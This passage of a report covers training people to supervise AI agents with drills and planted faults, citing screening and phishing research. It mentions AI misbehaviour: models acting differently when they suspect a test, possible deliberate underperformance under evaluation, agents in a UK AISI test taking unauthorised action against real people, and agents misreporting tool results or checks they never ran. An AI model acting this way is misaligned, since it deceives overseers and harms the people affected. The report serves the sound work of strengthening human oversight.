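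All of these lessons were about single answers to single questions. An agent may take 60 steps to finish a job, and a mistake at step 9 can affect everything after it. It helps to know that a model is bad at time zones, but the supervisor still has to notice that step 9 involved a time zone.

### Courses are easier to find than drills

The German regulator responsible for the AI Act gives a fair idea of what most staff can expect. Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy* suggests content in three stages:

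- Everyone learns the basics of data and AI, with general opportunities and risks, perhaps through role play.
- More advanced staff learn about the organisation's legal role, the technology it uses and the risks of that technology.
- Some people then receive training for their own role, with a technical, legal or ethical focus.

Companies can teach AI literacy however they like, including through self-study, and they don't need certificates. The regulator advises them to keep records, though, because a lack of AI literacy could count as a breach of their duty of care if someone is harmed. It also recommends refresher training when the systems change. Companies can also get free help. About 100 AI instructors work with small and medium-sized businesses in Germany, for example, and several organisations offer free online courses.

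Supervising agents would belong in the third stage, which has the least detail. The guidance includes no practice with an agent that goes wrong. Tutorials for particular tools can teach people to write instructions and set permissions, but a demonstration in which everything works may leave them trusting the tool too much.

Very few published drills for supervisors of AI agents make a trainee catch a failing agent and then show them what they missed. Companies and AI laboratories may run their own without publishing them, so such drills may be more common than the public record shows. But a hospital or town council looking for a tested exercise to copy would struggle to find one. AI ethicists are better served in one respect, because a draft European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2025), lists the competences they need and has a section on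 demonstrating them.

Researchers have built some of the parts a drill would need, including a list of failures to rehearse. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts 695 documented incidents into 12 types of failure. Every type occurred at both levels of autonomy the paper compared, so supervisors need to prepare for all of them even if an agent has to ask for approval more often. The paper also found that what people can see, stop and undo depends on how an organisation has set up the agent as well as on the underlying model. Supervisors therefore need to practise with a copy of their own set-up, because a deleted file may stay in a recycling bin for 30 days in one office and be gone at once in another.

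*ReplayRCA* (2026) describes a simulator of a back office in which an agent works through a task and pauses before every action that it can't undo. A supervisor sees the task, the agent's instructions, its tools and everything it has done so far. The supervisor can let the action go ahead or replace it with another, but can intervene only once per run, after which the agent carries on alone. Intervening counts against the supervisor if the agent would have succeeded anyway, and so does letting the agent make a mistake.

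The supervisor in this set-up is an AI model, but a person could do the same job with a more readable screen. The rules resemble those of the tunnel experiment by Jiang and colleagues, which also allowed one intervention per mission. Both set-ups let researchers compare what happened after an intervention with what would have happened without one.

Suppose a trainee supervises 20 runs, of which 12 would succeed without help. The trainee rescues five of the eight failing runs and spoils two of the good ones, so 15 succeed. A more anxious trainee rescues six but spoils seven, so 11 succeed, one fewer than if nobody had intervened. Counting only rescues would make the second trainee look better.

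A pause before every irreversible action also tells the trainee when to pay attention. A full course would need some runs without pauses, and some in which the agent finishes smoothly but hands over work with a hidden fault. The coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues is almost ready to use as a hidden-fault exercise. They conclude that people need help recognising when their evidence can't support the conclusion they are about to draw. An instructor could teach this by stopping trainees just before they approve a program and asking which mistake their last test would have revealed. An employer could run the exercise in an afternoon and, as in the experiment, show trainees their results between rounds.

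## Which lessons from robot teams hold for AI agents?

Findings about people are the most likely to carry over from robot teams to AI agents, because a person supervises in both cases. Someone who has only been told that an agent can fail will probably miss its first failure, as most people did in the life-support simulation. Lessons that depend on how the machine behaves are less likely to carry over. For example, experienced supervisors wait to see whether a stuck robot frees itself, but an AI agent that has misread its task may keep building on the mistake while the supervisor waits.

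### Where agents differ from robots

| Question | Robot team | AI agents | Effect on simulator training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an error visible? | Often, since a robot stops, falls or leaves its route | Often not, since wrong work can look finished | Hinders: there may be no cue to practise on |
| How fast does it spread? | Usually slowly, and to robots nearby | Quickly, to later steps and other agents | Hinders drills that stage one fault at a time |
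| Can anyone undo it? | Rarely after a crash | Often for files, rarely for payments or leaked data | Helps: trainees can practise stopping and restoring |
| Could the supervisor do the task? | Often, by steering | Not always | Hinders: a short course can't supply subject knowledge |
| How often does a new version arrive? | Hardware lasts for years, though its software changes sooner | Sometimes within months | Hinders lessons about particular weaknesses |
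| Does the machine behave the same in an exercise? | Yes, if the simulator runs the real software | Perhaps not, if the model notices the test | Hinders |

The largest difference between robots and AI agents is probably how visible their failures are. A drone that loses its link shows up as a frozen icon within seconds. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a working agent system in which failures that looked like plausible results went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. Instructors can't teach people to spot faults that show no sign, but exercises are most useful for this kind of fault because trainees find out the same day what they missed.

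Errors also spread further with AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent can misreport what a tool returned, and the mistake then affects the rest of its plan. In a team of agents, one may also fail to pass on information another needs. An exercise should therefore let an error continue past the first wrong step and record how far it spreads before the trainee stops it.

The main difference that helps training is the chance to undo an agent's mistakes. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, has a companion report on managing agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). The report describes systems that bundle an agent's actions so that a person can reverse them together. It also describes ways to respond without shutting an agent down, such as slowing it, pausing it or cutting off its access to sensitive files. A paused agent doesn't run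 out of battery as a drone can, so its supervisor may have more time to think. Trainees can practise each response and then start again from the same point.

Lessons about one model's weak spots may go out of date with the next version. The skill of working out where a result is likely to be wrong and testing there should stay useful longer. A company can also test a new model with an old exercise on the day it arrives.

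### Does an agent behave the same way in an exercise?

A drone's autopilot runs the same code in real and simulated flights, but a language model may notice signs of a test and act differently. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models detect tests, explains that this can distort results in either direction. A model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because actions in a simulation have no consequences.

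In *SayDo* (2026), AI models controlled simulated robots. When one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, appeared to suspect a test in its written reasoning, it acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous tasks, compared with 39% otherwise. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, because a task with an obvious hazard could both look like a test and be easier to refuse. When models controlled a robot step by step, signs of suspicion appeared in only 6% of the hazardous runs with visible reasoning.

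If agents behave better in exercises than in real use, trainees will learn to trust them too much. Planted faults partly solve this, because the instructor supplies the bad behaviour. Realistic tasks should help too. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that signs of a model noticing it was being tested were roughly 100 to 1,000 times as common in traditional alignment tests as in real use. In simulations of ordinary use, the rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones. An instructor would therefore do better to base exercises on recent real work than on invented puzzles.

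### A simulator that contains the real agent

AI agents have a large advantage over robots for training because the real agent can run inside the simulator. A drone simulator has to imitate rotors, wind and cameras, but a coding agent works with files and programs, which an instructor can copy into a sandbox, an isolated set of computers. The agent runs there with the same model, permissions and screen, so trainees don't risk learning the quirks of an imitation. The instructor can also save the state of the sandbox just before a trainee intervenes, then continue from that state without the intervention to see what difference the trainee made.

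The instructor still has to simulate customers and colleagues, and the sandbox has to be closed. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was running a cyber test in which agents had internet access and some safety filters were off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the researchers weren't yet sure how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario. Trainees don't need agents with their safety filters off, but an exercise should still have no internet access, working passwords or real customer data.

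### An exercise with five coding agents

In this invented exercise, a trainee supervises five coding agents that maintain a copy of an online shop. The agents finish 100 tasks over two four-hour sessions, so the trainee has an average of 4.8 minutes for each. The trainee can accept a result, send it back or stop the agent.

The instructor has planted faults in 20 of the tasks by altering an agent's work before the trainee sees it. All the altered programs still pass their automatic tests. One program ignores refunds. In another task, the agent's report describes a check that it never ran. In a third, one agent records prices in cents and two others treat them as dollars. In a fourth, an agent is about to delete an old customer table that the shop still uses.

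Someone also has to review the other 80 tasks closely beforehand, because real agents make mistakes of their own, and a trainee who spots one could otherwise lose points for a false alarm.

The trainee catches 16 of the 20 faults, a hit rate of 80%, and wrongly sends back eight of the 80 sound results, a false-alarm rate of 10%. These rates give a d′ of about 2.1, the same as the first trainee's in the search for hikers.

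With only 20 faults, luck has a large effect on the score. The Wilson formula gives a 95% interval for a proportion $\hat p$ from $n$ cases:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p = 0.8$, $n = 20$ and $z = 1.96$, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. The trainee very probably catches more than half of faults like these, but the result isn't enough to certify that they catch 80% or to conclude that they are better than a colleague who caught 13.

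With a pass mark of 16, a trainee who catches 70% of faults in the long run would still pass about one time in four, and one who catches exactly 80% would fail more than a third of the time. The instructor would need to test a trainee on about 250 faults to estimate the rate to within five percentage points. An employer might want confidence that a supervisor catches at least 95% of disasters such as a deleted database, and the trainee would have to catch 59 in a row to give that confidence.

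The exercise gives stronger evidence that someone isn't ready than that they are. If a trainee caught only six of the 20, the interval would be about 15% to 52%, so the employer could safely hold them back.

Adding more faults would narrow the interval but wouldn't make the faults representative. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, success depended heavily on the defect, so an instructor can raise or lower the average by choosing different defects. The formula also assumes that the faults are independent. If five of 20 faults depend on the same gap in the trainee's knowledge, the exercise provides less information than 20 independent faults would.

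Faults would also be much rarer at work. In the exercise, 16 of the trainee's 24 objections were right. If only two tasks in 100 were faulty, and the trainee caught faults and raised false alarms at the same rates, only about one objection in seven would be right. A supervisor who is wrong that often may well start objecting less.

### Planted items at airport security

One way to test people under ordinary conditions is to add practice items to their real work. Airports do this with threat image projection, in which software inserts a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the scans of some passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4% of them. If the screener presses the alarm button, the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictional.

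Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these events from 728 screeners at one European airport. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them rather than chance. Reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication, took about 100 events per person. Decisions about an individual, such as ordering retraining, need at least 0.8, which took 159 to 324 events per person, depending on the half-year.

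The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability changes when a test becomes $k$ times as long:

$$r_2 = \frac{k r_1}{1 + (k-1) r_1}$$

If 100 events give a reliability of 0.7, then 20 give only 0.32, so chance would account for about two-thirds of the variation between screeners' scores. Agent supervisors may differ from each other more than trained screeners do, which would raise the reliability, but the low figure is another reason not to rank people on 20 faults.

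Screeners who found more fictional threats also did better in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle prohibited items through the checkpoint. But screeners found a larger share of the fictional threats than of the smuggled items, so someone who finds 90% of fictional threats won't necessarily catch 90% of real ones.

It's less clear that planted items make people better. Hit rates at the airport rose over four years, but screeners may have learned to recognise the images. The data also lacked usable false-alarm rates, which laboratory studies suggest matter. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) had people search for simulated tumours. Adding images that always contained a target raised the share of images with targets from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of their two experiments, people then found more real targets but also raised more false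 alarms, and their ability to tell targets from non-targets stayed about the same.

Short bursts of frequent targets with feedback may work better. In a study summarised in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, they were the only one of seven remedies that helped people find rare targets, though they too increased false alarms. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the improvement lasted when threats became rare again. But Chen and Howe cite research in which the effect wore off within a few dozen cases.

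The kind of planted item matters as well. In research that Chen and Howe review, often seeing one kind of tool helped people find a rarer tool, but often seeing water bottles didn't help them find guns. So a company that plants only wrong calculations shouldn't expect its supervisors to notice an agent that reveals customers' names.

Most supervisors of agents also review too little work to be scored individually. Screeners saw an average of 345 fictional threats every six months. If 3% of results had planted faults, a supervisor who reviews 40 results a week would need more than a year and a half to see 100 of these faults, and by then the company may have replaced the agent. A team of 20 would see 100 in about a month, which is enough to tell whether the team is becoming less careful overall.

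### What simulated phishing adds

Office workers already meet one kind of planted item, the fake phishing email, which opens a training page if they click its link. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) tested this on more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organisation over eight months. They randomly assigned each employee to one of four kinds of training or to a control group that saw only an error page.

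On average, people in the training groups clicked on fake emails 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of email made a much bigger difference. In the control group, 1.6% clicked on a fake password reset and 31% on a notice about vacation policy. One of the study's researchers said in a talk that whoever controls the fake emails controls the failure rate (Dameff (2025), in *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting*).

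People completed only 24% of the training sessions, and more than half ended within ten seconds. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail later. Finishing a static page had no such benefit, which suggests that the interactive lesson itself helped a little, even if the people who finished it may have been more careful to begin with.

People who use agents for their own work are in a similar position to these employees, because checking is a side duty for them too. If they miss a planted fault, a pop-up explanation probably won't teach them much. Reviewing the recording with an instructor during working hours would be harder to ignore, though Ho and colleagues didn't test anything like that.

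### Would better tools do more than training?

With training results this weak, an employer could reasonably spend the money on better tools instead. A better screen helps everyone who uses it, including people who skipped the course, and its benefit doesn't fade the way training does between refresher courses.

*Intelligent support for Human Oversight* (Klößner, Belo and colleagues, 2026) describes a display under development for supervising drones, which uses predictions of where the supervisor will look to choose what to highlight. It shows eight readings for each of four drones. The software learned to highlight a reading when the supervisor's knowledge of it was probably out of date, with a penalty for each highlight to avoid flooding the screen. It often highlighted critical events such as a failed rotor, but it missed some, and the researchers have so far tested it only with simulated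 users.

*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a plan by the research organisation Transluce to train an AI assistant that answers questions about another AI model. For example, someone might ask whether a model deliberately does worse when it thinks it is being evaluated. The assistant would write a program that compares the model's answers with and without a warning that it is being tested. A person could then run the program and examine the evidence.

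A third approach is to ask people for fewer decisions. Under graduated autonomy, an agent needs approval for many actions at first and for fewer as it proves reliable, but people still approve irreversible or high-stakes actions. Bengio and colleagues recommend this partly to limit approval fatigue. Gomes and McPeak give the same reason for a feature of the coding tool Cursor that makes autonomy "more like a dial than a switch", though they work for the company that sells it.

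These are good reasons to improve the tools first, especially where software can check something reliably. But each approach still requires human judgement. The drone supervisor has to decide what to do about the failed rotor, and Transluce's user has to decide whether the program answers the question. Bengio and colleagues warn that AI developers increasingly use AI to supervise AI, and that people may struggle to verify the result. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools are necessary, but note that explanations can be wrong and can increase misplaced trust.

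Graduated autonomy depends on supervisors even more directly, because an agent's track record includes only the failures that somebody noticed. If an agent makes ten mistakes in 200 tasks and its supervisor catches four, its failure rate appears to be 2% when it is really 5%, so a poor supervisor makes the agent look ready for more freedom. Planted faults could help correct this by showing roughly what share of mistakes the supervisor catches. A new version of the agent would also need a new record.

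*Mechanizing the User's Eye* suggests how to divide the work between tools and people. In the system it describes, people looking at the output caught about 70% of incidents, while automated tests caught almost none of the plausible-looking failures. The developers then built a monitor that checks daily for all known patterns of plausible-looking failure. When they tried it on four failures it had not been built around, it caught none. Software can take over the search for familiar mistakes, but people still have to find the unfamiliar ones, which are the hardest to train for.

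People must still use their judgement, but a course may not improve it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) proposes that organisations test whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence and authority to make an independent judgement. The exercise with five agents could test some of these. If the trainee finds the four missed faults when given an extra hour, the problem is more likely to be workload. If they find them only with a clearer log, the screen needs to be improved. If neither helps, the trainee may lack subject knowledge or practice. An employer could also give one group of supervisors a new tool and another a course, then compare how many of the same planted faults each group catches.
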